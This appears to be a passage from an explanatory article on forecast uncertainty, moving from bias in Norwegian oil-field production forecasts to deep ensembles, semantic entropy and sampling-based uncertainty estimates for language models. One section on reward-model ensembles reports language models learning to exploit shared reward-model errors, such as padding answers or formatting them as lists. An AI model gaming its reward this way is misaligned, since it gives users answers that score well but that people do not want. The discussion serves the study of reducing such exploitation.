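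This evidence is weak. Two slowly changing series over 22 years can easily correlate by chance, especially if a researcher tries several lags. Nesvold and Bratvold later tried to predict the forecast errors of individual fields from 16 features, including the oil price two years before approval, field size, water depth and the number of appraisal wells. None of their machine-learning models did better than guessing the average error. Nesvold and Bratvold had also thought it plausible that high prices, rather than low ones, would encourage optimism. Deception is still possible, but the oil price is no longer good evidence of it.

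Choosing which fields to develop could make the forecasts for those fields too optimistic, even if the forecasting method was unbiased. Suppose the fields a company considers would yield 100 units on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and its forecasts are unbiased but have random errors with the same standard deviation. The company develops only fields with a forecast above 120. These have an average forecast of 137 but an average yield of 118, a shortfall of 13%, because errors pushed many of their forecasts above 120. If the company draws a P10–P90 range of 26 units either side of each forecast, about 31% of the developed fields yield less than their P10, and only 69% fall within the range instead of the intended 80%.

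Selection could also explain a link with the oil price. If low prices raise the bar from 120 to 140, the average shortfall grows from 13% to 17%, even though everyone still forecasts honestly.

Oil exploration, where companies choose which prospects to drill, shows how large the combined effect of bias and selection may be. According to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses*, companies overestimated the resources in 195 exploration wells from 1990 to 1997 by an average factor of 2.5. Selection may also matter within a single project, because software that searches a reservoir model for the best well positions will tend to choose places where the model is too favourable.

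Nobody can measure selection directly in the Norwegian data, because rejected fields produce no oil. In the example, selection accounts for much of the optimism in the follow-up, but coverage stays well above the 50% observed. Larger forecast errors would strengthen the effect of selection. A reasonable guess is that selection and honest overconfidence both contribute, along with an unknown amount of deception.

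Moving each forecast toward the average corrects for selection. In the example, half of the variation in the forecasts is error, so a field with a raw forecast of 140 should get a central forecast of 120, halfway back to the average. A company that adjusted every forecast this way could select the best fields without being disappointed on average.

### Correcting forecasts from past errors

Reference-class forecasting uses the outcomes of similar past projects to set or correct a new forecast. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether earlier errors came from honest mistakes, deception or selection, as long as the same causes still apply.

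Nesvold and Bratvold tried a simple correction. For each year of production, they chose one multiplier for the mean, so that past forecasts would have been right on average. They chose separate multipliers for P10 and P90, so that about 10% of outcomes would have fallen outside the range on each side. They then tested the multipliers on fields they hadn't used to calculate them.

| Production up to year | Multiply P10 by | Multiply mean by | Multiply P90 by |
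|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

The invented field introduced at the start had a P10 of 6 million cubic metres, a central forecast of 8 and a P90 of 11 for its first four years. If we treat the 8 as a mean, the correction changes these figures to 2.5, 6.3 and 10.9, with most of the change at the low end. Actual production was 5.2, which is below the original P10 but well inside the new range.

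They also built a forecast that needed no reservoir model. They averaged the production curves of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields, giving more weight to those closest in size to the new field. They then stretched the result to the new field's expected lifetime and scaled it to the volume its operator expected to recover. For P10 and P90, they multiplied this curve by 0.4 and 1.6.

The skill score used to compare the methods is one minus the ratio of a forecast's score to that of the reference forecast. Zero means the forecast is no better than the reference, and a negative value means it is worse. The operators' forecasts had negative skill in every year tested, and the corrected forecasts did only slightly better than the reference. This is an embarrassing result for an expensive modelling effort, though the reference is better informed than it appears because it uses the operator's estimate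 of the total volume.

A correction that used the operator's submitted P10, mean and P90 did no better than one that used the mean alone. Spread is useful as a warning only if it is larger where the errors are larger, and there was little sign of that here. With 71 fields and simple multipliers, however, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

A correction also goes out of date if the bias changes. When Nesvold and Bratvold calculated the multipliers from fields that started production by 2013 and applied them to later ones, the corrected forecasts were still too optimistic, although their ranges were much better than the original ranges.

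Petutschnig (2019), in *An analysis of the petroleum industry's inability to deliver on early production*, used Bayes' theorem to combine the record of past fields, as the prior, with the operator's forecast, as a noisy signal about the new field. The result usually has a lower mean and a wider range than the operator's forecast. As in the selection example, the estimate is pulled towards the average, but the forecast gets more weight if such forecasts have been reliable.

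Companies often struggle to put reference-class forecasting into practice, according to *Curbing Optimism and Overconfidence Bias in Forecasting* (2023), the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's announcement of a talk by Bratvold. Nesvold and Bratvold concede that most geoscientists and engineers will find the method deeply unsatisfactory because it ignores nearly everything they know about the rock.

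### Why weather forecasters learn faster

Weather services also use ensembles, and their forecasts have improved. Bratvold and colleagues cite figures showing that seven-day forecasts had become as accurate as five-day forecasts were 22 years earlier. Weather services run their ensembles every day and soon observe the actual weather, so they can score each forecast, notice when their ranges are too narrow and test a correction within months.

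By a rough calculation, a forecaster needs about 64 independent outcomes to distinguish coverage of 70% from the promised 80% with reasonable confidence. One weather station records 64 days in about two months, but neighbouring days are related, so it needs longer to collect the equivalent of 64 independent outcomes. Norway approved 85 fields in 23 years. At that rate, 64 fields take about 17 years, plus another four years of production before the last one can be counted. A single company would need much longer, and its staff and methods would have changed in the meantime.

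Every month, the Norwegian Offshore Directorate compares national production with an official forecast. Combined oil and gas output was 3% below the forecast in October 2025, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway Misses Production Forecast as October Output Slips* (2025), and 5.6% above it in January 2026, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Oil, Gas Volumes Outperform Forecasts in January* (2026). These forecasts are much easier than the ones companies make before they develop a field, because they cover close to 100 fields whose errors partly cancel, and most of those fields have already been producing for years.

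## Deep ensembles: training a network from several random starts

Machine-learning researchers usually build a deep ensemble by training several neural networks separately from different random starting weights. They can check the ensemble's spread without waiting years for the outcomes. The networks often disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement is a useful warning. In several experiments, however, larger networks disagreed less, and all the networks in an ensemble can learn the same mistake.

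### The procedure

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave this recipe for networks that sort inputs into classes:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
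2. Create several networks of the same design, five by default, and set their weights at random.
3. Train each network separately on the whole dataset, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Optionally, also train on copies of the examples with small changes chosen to increase the loss, which makes the predictions less sensitive to such changes.
5. For a new input, average the networks' probabilities with equal weight.

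If the output is a quantity, each network predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, the same formula that applied to geological scenarios.

Many older kinds of ensemble train each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and got worse results, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The members of a deep ensemble therefore share the same data, design and loss, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. Reservoir engineers, by contrast, deliberately vary the rock properties in their models before fitting them to the data.

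### Why different starts lead to different functions

Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. A large network can fit its examples in many ways, and the starting weights influence which one it reaches. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. These models may still behave very differently on other kinds of data.

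D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the duration of the illness D. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only this difference. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a day. A ten-day illness with a β of 0.3 fits, and so does a two-day illness with a β of 0.7. About 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, but only about 5% in the second. When they fitted the model step by step, the starting value of D determined which forecast they got. Reservoir models that match the same production history can also give different forecasts.

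They then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted how its accuracy on the pixelated ones would compare with the others'. On average, two of the classifiers disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs and about 51% of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

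The same happened with text. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models were about equally good at the task, but they differed widely in how closely they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

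Retraining does not reveal every fault. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict cancer in the training images, so any network trained well on those images would tend to use them. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification because they would expect identically trained networks to share it. The networks in an ensemble might all classify an unmarked cancer as benign with high confidence, just as a thousand reservoir models that all assume channels can give similar but wrong predictions for a field whose sand lies in sheets.

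### Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

An ensemble can be unsure because each member is unsure or because the members disagree. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, allows researchers to separate the two. For probabilities p(y) over the possible answers y, it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.

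Let pₘ be the prediction of member m, and let p̄ be the average of all M predictions. Because p̄ is an average, the total entropy is

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) log₂ p̄(y)

Writing log₂ p̄(y) as log₂ pₘ(y) − log₂ [pₘ(y)/p̄(y)] splits this into two terms:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) log₂ [pₘ(y)/p̄(y)]

The first term is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The second is their disagreement, meaning how far their predictions are from the average prediction. This disagreement is never negative, and it is zero only if all members give the same probabilities.

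Take a yes-or-no question and three members:

| Probability of "yes" from each member | Total entropy | Average within members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have the same average prediction, so a user who saw only the average could not tell them apart.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls the split standard for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for deciding when a model should decline to answer. Researchers usually treat the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic because, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, the first term is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which model was right. But this reading assumes that one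 of the members is right. Three networks that had learned nothing about a question could all answer 0.5, and their shared ignorance would then count as aleatoric uncertainty.

The way the formula scores complete ignorance is also debatable. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the disagreement is about 0.28 bits. If the coin certainly always lands the same way up, but nobody knows which, the disagreement is 1 bit. Someone in the second case knows more about the coin but gets a higher score for epistemic uncertainty.

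Wimmer and colleagues tested how such conflicts arise by training ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits from 1 to 9 into three groups, then showing them zeros, which belonged to none of the groups. With ordinary training images, few zeros caused full disagreement. When the colour of each training image indicated its group, the networks often assigned the same zero to different groups, each with near-total confidence. The zeros were equally new to both ensembles, so the amount of disagreement depended on what the networks had learned to rely on, and networks that had all learned the same shortcut could have agreed.

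### Early evidence with unfamiliar data

The first results were encouraging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added networks to the ensemble, as it should for images that belong to none of the training classes. The networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

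In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison using images they had blurred, distorted or otherwise damaged in 80 ways. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage increased. Ensembles of ten were the best calibrated under heavy damage, and ensembles of five gave most of that benefit. On handwritten digits, however, a method that learns a probability distribution for the weights did better than ensembles under large shifts.

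These results established that an ensemble usually beats one of its members. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether disagreement among the members explains the improvement. The members disagreed more about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. But among images on which individual members were equally unsure, the amount of disagreement was nearly the same for both kinds. Disagreement therefore added little to what the members' own probabilities already showed about which images were unfamiliar.

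Abe and colleagues also found that one larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and calibration. Making a network bigger does not always help, though. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the width of some single networks and seen no improvement under medium or heavy damage. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy, which is a fairer test of whether disagreement among an ensemble's members offers anything that a single network can't.

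### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that in deep ensembles of small image classifiers, larger networks usually disagreed less. They might be expected to disagree more, since they can fit the same data in more ways. The study compared each network size with the next larger one for three image collections. Disagreement increased in at most 17% of the comparisons, and in none for handwritten digits.

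Kirsch (2024) suggests in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that a wide network may already work like an average of many smaller ones. Averaging reduces the spread: if the probabilities from single networks have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of independent groups of 16 have a standard deviation of only 0.05. The individual networks still disagree just as much, but someone who compares only the group averages can't see it.

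Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups and treated each group's average as one member of an ensemble. As the groups grew, the members disagreed less about unfamiliar images, and their disagreement became slightly worse at detecting those images. In ensembles of single networks, widening the networks also reduced disagreement, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by switching off different weights, and they disagreed almost as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble.

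This is consistent with the idea of a hidden ensemble but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it. Less disagreement was not always harmful. In the experiment that widened networks trained on digits, the ensembles of wider networks were slightly better at recognising pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. But a disagreement threshold set on small networks would still fail on large ones, because an amount of disagreement that was normal for the small networks would be rare for the large ones.

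Fellaji and colleagues restored the disagreement by training ten networks on a ten-class problem and nudging each towards a different class, as if one in every 21 training examples carried that label. Disagreement then rose with network size in at least 96% of the comparisons, and accuracy did not suffer. But the extra disagreement did not help identify mistakes. For photographs of house numbers, the chance that a wrong answer caused more disagreement than a right one fell from 83% to 78%, and it fell slightly for the other two collections. Detection of unfamiliar images improved for two collections and got worse for the third. As with covariance inflation in reservoir models, more spread is useful only if it appears where predictions are less reliable.

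In ensembles of networks that process graphs, such as road maps or molecules, the members can show almost no disagreement from the start. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets. In classification, an ensemble gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with about 20% more in well-known image studies. When the networks predicted quantities, the gain was typically about 5%, mostly because averaging made the central prediction slightly more accurate.

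The worst result came from forecasts of traffic speed on a road network, where a lower score is better. A single network scored 2.51 and the ensemble 2.39. A forecast that gave every road the same average speed and the same wide range scored 1.37. The ensemble's central predictions were better than this crude forecast's, but its ranges were far too narrow. A Gaussian process, which is mathematically close to kriging, scored 0.98, so useful ranges were possible with the same data.

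Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to the way these networks pass information between neighbouring points, which makes predictions for neighbours similar. All members fit the known speeds, so their predictions agree at the measured points. If those predictions also change little from one point to the next, they cannot differ much in between. The members' weights were quite different, and a network built by averaging them usually did worse than a single member. Comparing weights would therefore have overstated how much the members' predictions differed.

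### Cheaper ensembles of language models

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computing to train and run as a single network. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, which has 340 million weights, but current language models are far larger. A developer with enough computing power for five copies could instead train one better model, and Abe and colleagues' results suggest that this might bring much of the same benefit.

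Researchers who want an ensemble therefore usually keep one trained model fixed and vary a small addition to it. The most common addition is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter adds 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. Training five adapters takes much less computation than training five models, but all five share everything the original model learned or failed to learn from its training text.

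Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, tried to make such an ensemble as varied as possible by giving the adapters different sizes, positions in the model, learning rates and resamples of the data. Their system uses the lowest and highest probability the adapters give each answer, rather than the average. It commits to an answer only if its lowest probability exceeds the highest for every other answer. If the adapters give Paris between 0.6 and 0.8 and Lyon between 0.1 and 0.3, the system answers Paris. If the ranges overlap, such as 0.35 to 0.8 for Paris and 0.15 to 0.5 for Lyon, it returns both.

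On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer only when every adapter ranked it first. This happened 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. The remaining 2–11% were unanimous mistakes, which no measure of disagreement over the top answer could have caught. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying text, the adapters disagreed more often, but the system still committed on 65–71% of questions, down from 87–92%.

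On open-ended questions with a supporting text, the method was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than rival methods that answered the same share of questions. The three underlying models had 7 to 9 billion weights, so the experiment does not show how much adapters on a leading model would disagree.

Another substitute is to fit an approximate probability distribution to the adapter's weights and draw several versions of the adapter from it. Laplace-LoRA trains one adapter and then fits a bell-shaped distribution around its weights, while BLoB learns the distribution during training. Both take less computation than training many adapters, but the versions may all be variations on one solution.

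Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan measured this problem in image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles* (2019). When they varied the weights around one trained network, the predictions stayed similar, even if the weights moved a long way. Networks trained from new starting points gave much more varied predictions at the same accuracy, and the gap was wider for harder problems and more powerful networks. In Vieira and colleagues' traffic example, however, a network with a distribution over its weights scored 1.32 and beat the ensemble. New starting points often produce more variety, but not if they all lead to the same function.

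### Reward-model ensembles

Developers also use ensembles while training language models. A reward model is a network that scores answers, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Where the reward model's scores are wrong, the language model may learn to produce answers that score well but that people don't want. Software that chooses where to place wells exploits errors in a reservoir model in the same way.

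The developer can train several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. Suppose three reward models give a sound answer 6, 6 and 7, and a padded one 9, 4 and 5. The padded answer would win on the first model's score alone, but the sound one wins on the lowest score, 6 to 4. If all three models overrate long lists and give a poor list 8, 8 and 9, the list wins under either rule.

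Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested such rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (October 2023). When a program picked the best of many sampled answers, the ensembles almost eliminated the harm from optimizing for high scores. When the researchers trained the language model on the scores, the ensembles reduced the harm, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, so the tests could not reveal errors it shared with the ensemble.

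Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *Helping or Herding?* Ensembles beat single reward models, and worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final stage. Neither kind stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all the members shared. When trained for helpfulness, for example, the language model increasingly formatted its answers as lists.

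## Asking one language model the same question many times

Sampling one language model several times needs no further training. A program asks the model the same question ten times with different random seeds and treats the answers as an ensemble. If the answers differ widely, the user has good reason to distrust any single one. Agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but the model can repeat the same mistake all ten times.

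### Semantic entropy step by step

The model in the earlier example gave some probability to each of three birth years for an engineer, 1871, 1874 and 1869. The temperature has to be high enough for all three years to appear, because near zero the ten answers would almost always be 1871.

The program also has to ignore differences in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Semantic entropy does this by measuring how widely the answers are divided among different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculated it like this:

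1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group. If the two answers imply each other, given the question, they share a group. If an answer matches no group, it starts a new one. A second language model, GPT-3.5, makes these comparisons.
3. Work out each group's share of the probability, p(c).
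4. Calculate the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the number of answers in the group divided by ten. A fuller version adds up the probabilities the network assigned to those answers, corrected for length because a long answer's probability is a product of more factors. The two versions performed about equally well, but the simple one also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available to users.

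Suppose seven of the ten answers are 1871, two are 1874 and one is 1869. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit used for deep ensembles.

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong. Ten draws can also miss another answer that the model sometimes gives. An answer with a probability of 10% fails to appear in ten draws 35% of the time, and finding a rare harmful answer may take many thousands of draws.

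### AUROC and the original results

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose three wrong answers have entropies of 1.03, 0.80 and 0, and two right ones have entropies of 0.33 and 0. They form six pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has higher entropy in four pairs, ties in one and has lower entropy in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. AUROC measures only how well entropy ranks wrong answers above right ones. The number of errors left among the low-entropy answers also depends on how often the model is wrong.

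Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and simple arithmetic. They withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the best one was true scored 0.698.

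They also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and a program extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a language model wrote questions the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims whose answers varied were more likely to be false, and this check detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

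These were good results for 2024, but some of the variation between tests matters more than the average. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reran the method on Falcon-7B, one of the original models. The AUROC ranged from 0.665 on general-knowledge questions to 0.831 on life-science questions. A company that relied on the published average could find that the method performs worse on its own questions.

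### Errors by the grader

Calculating an AUROC requires grading each answer as right or wrong, and when there are thousands of answers, a program usually does the grading. Random grading mistakes make a method look worse than it is. If a method's true AUROC is 0.80, half the answers are wrong, and the program mislabels a random 10% of the right answers and a random 10% of the wrong ones, the measured AUROC falls to 0.74.

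Other grading mistakes can make a method look better. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, one sampled answer dates the launch of a television service to 1998 and two others date it to 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these compatible answers as different in meaning, so the entropy was high. If the grader made the same mistake and marked "1998" wrong because the reference answer was the full date, the high entropy would count as a successful warning of an error, even though "1998" was not an error.

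Many studies now use a language model as the grader. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, chose a 70-billion-weight Llama model, citing evidence that such judges are the most reliable of existing automatic methods. But even the best automatic grader is sometimes wrong, so a difference of one or two AUROC points between uncertainty methods may not mean much.

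### Questions with several right answers

Most of the early tests used questions with one right answer. When entropy is high on such questions, many of the model's answers must be wrong. If the answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, for example, at most 70% of them can be right. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Illusion of Certainty*. For low entropy, they could prove only the weaker result that confident answers are usually right if the model performs well on average.

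High entropy is a false warning when a question has several right answers, like the earlier request for a fictional sea captain's name. A model that chooses evenly among eight suitable names has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and is never wrong. The opposite error occurs when a question is too vague to answer but entropy is low because the model answers only one interpretation and gives the same answer each time.

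In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored how well each method would choose answers to discard, from 0 for no better than random to 1 for as good as possible.

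| Questions in the test | Score for semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.589 |
| Several right answers | 0.429 |
| One right answer, mixed with vague questions | 0.444 |
| All three kinds | 0.425 |

Almost no model replied with a question about the missing detail, and uncertainty scores were lower for vague questions than for ordinary wrong answers. All 16 methods compared did worse when the test was not limited to single-answer questions.

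Tomov and colleagues report a steeper decline. They used a measure similar to AUROC that scores how well a method ranks pairs of questions by epistemic uncertainty. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on single-answer trivia, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on one set of questions with several answers and 0.57 to 0.67 on another.

Part of that gap comes from their definition of a well-informed model. They counted how often facts appear together in Wikipedia and expected a model's answers to follow the same proportions. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, the proportions are 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that always answered "Elsa" would count as very uncertain, although every answer would be correct. Goloburda and colleagues accepted any valid name, which is closer to what most users need, and their results suggest that semantic entropy works less well on such questions but is still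 useful.

### Reasoning models

Many current models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized models of this kind on 17 tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Most of the questions were multiple choice or had numerical answers, so the researchers could skip grouping answers by meaning and use the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a number.

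| AUROC | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

With two samples, the answers either match or differ, and the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the gap between how often they differ when the answer is wrong and how often they differ when it is right. For the humanities, the gap was therefore about 27 percentage points. Disagreement did help identify wrong answers, but the two samples also matched on many wrong answers.

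Del and colleagues also ran one model, gpt-oss-20b, with long and with short reasoning, using the same total compute. Agreement between samples was a markedly weaker signal with long reasoning. They suggest that a model may consider and reject several solutions within one long answer, so separate samples would show less of its uncertainty.

The results also varied between models. On school-level arithmetic problems, agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek-R1-8B but only 0.60 for Qwen3-30B-A3B at the same temperature. A method that works on one reasoning model may therefore not work on another.

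### Confident errors

Ten answers from one model are like ten realisations of one geological concept. They show how much that model's beliefs vary, but they can't reveal an answer the model gives almost no probability. *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language models, similarly argues that most current methods group a model's outputs and measure their consistency, so they can't detect stable but incorrect answers.

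When a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked, the answer is called a confident error. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which five sampled answers are all wrong in the same way and semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for a different kind of mistake, the confabulation, which is both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They say the method does not address errors caused by false training data, systematic faults in reasoning, or training that rewards misleading the user.

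*Semantic Energy* goes further, claiming that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty. This is too strong, because uncertainty about the engineer's birth year is epistemic, and semantic entropy detects it when the answers vary. But semantic entropy misses ignorance when the model consistently gives the same false answer.

The share of errors that are confident depends on the model and the questions, but the AUROC gives a rough estimate. Suppose confident errors have the same distribution of entropy as right answers, and so score higher than them half the time, while other errors score higher 90% of the time. An AUROC of 0.79, as in the original tests, would then mean that about 28% of errors are confident. If the other errors always had higher entropy than right answers, the figure would be 42%. With the 90% assumption, Del and colleagues' eight-sample results give about 27%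 in mathematics and 47% in the humanities. These estimates depend on the assumption that errors come in two kinds, but they suggest that confident errors are a substantial share of the total.

Agreement among samples is still useful for filtering out errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and its ten samples are unanimous on 600 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. If a user accepts only the 650 unanimous answers, the error rate falls from 20% to about 8%. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten would expose few of the remaining 50 errors if the model almost always gives the same wrong answer to those questions.

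### How later training narrows the answers

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks reward. Fine-tuning can concentrate the probability on fewer answers. Manchingal and colleagues point out that a model may strongly favour one answer because the evidence supports it, or because fine-tuning happened to settle on one of several answers that the data left open. The probabilities look the same in both cases.

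Suppose later training raises the probability of 1871 from 45% to 97%, with 2% for 1874 and 1% for 1869, without teaching the model anything about the engineer. Ten samples would then all agree 74% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature to 2 would lower the probability of 1871 to about 80%, but it would do the same to a correct answer with a probability of 97%. Covariance inflation has the same weakness in reservoir ensembles.

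Tomov and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction training. On single-answer trivia, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen 2.5, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1. So instruction training can make sampling much less informative, but it doesn't always. The comparison doesn't establish that narrower answers caused the two declines, and developers would have to check this for each model.

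### Changing the question as well as the seed

A reservoir team can vary the geological concept as well as the random seed. For a single language model, the nearest equivalent to varying the concept is varying the question. Farquhar and colleagues suggested extending their method by rephrasing the question, as a form of cross-examination.

Suppose a model is asked three questions about the engineer, ten times each. It always answers 1871 when asked for the engineer's birth year or in which year the engineer was born. But when asked how old the engineer turned in 1900, it always answers 26, which implies 1874. The answers to each question have an entropy of 0, while the 30 implied birth years together split 20 to 10 and have an entropy of 0.64 nats. All of that uncertainty comes from differences between the wordings, so repeating the original question would not have revealed it, however many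 times it was asked.

When a model's answers differ between rewordings with the same meaning, that is a sign its knowledge is unreliable. The same arithmetic can be applied to clarifications of a question, where disagreement is a sign that the question is vague. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes methods that generate several clarifications and measure how the answers change. Suppose a user asks, "Who won the championship in 2024?" If the model names one team whenever the question specifies football and another whenever it specifies basketball, it may know both answers, and the program should ask the user which sport they meant. If the answers vary even after the sport is specified, the model probably doesn't know.

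*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues against using answers to detect vagueness at all. If a question doesn't specify the sport, a model that knows of only one championship might name the same team whichever sport was meant, and the vagueness would go unnoticed. The paper instead proposes listing the plausible interpretations of the question and estimating the ambiguity from those, which takes much less computation because the model doesn't generate any answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a separate signal for ambiguity helps to predict errors from uncertainty scores, though its models need training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

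Leading models still give inconsistent answers to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form families of four closely related questions. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%) when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and related questions.

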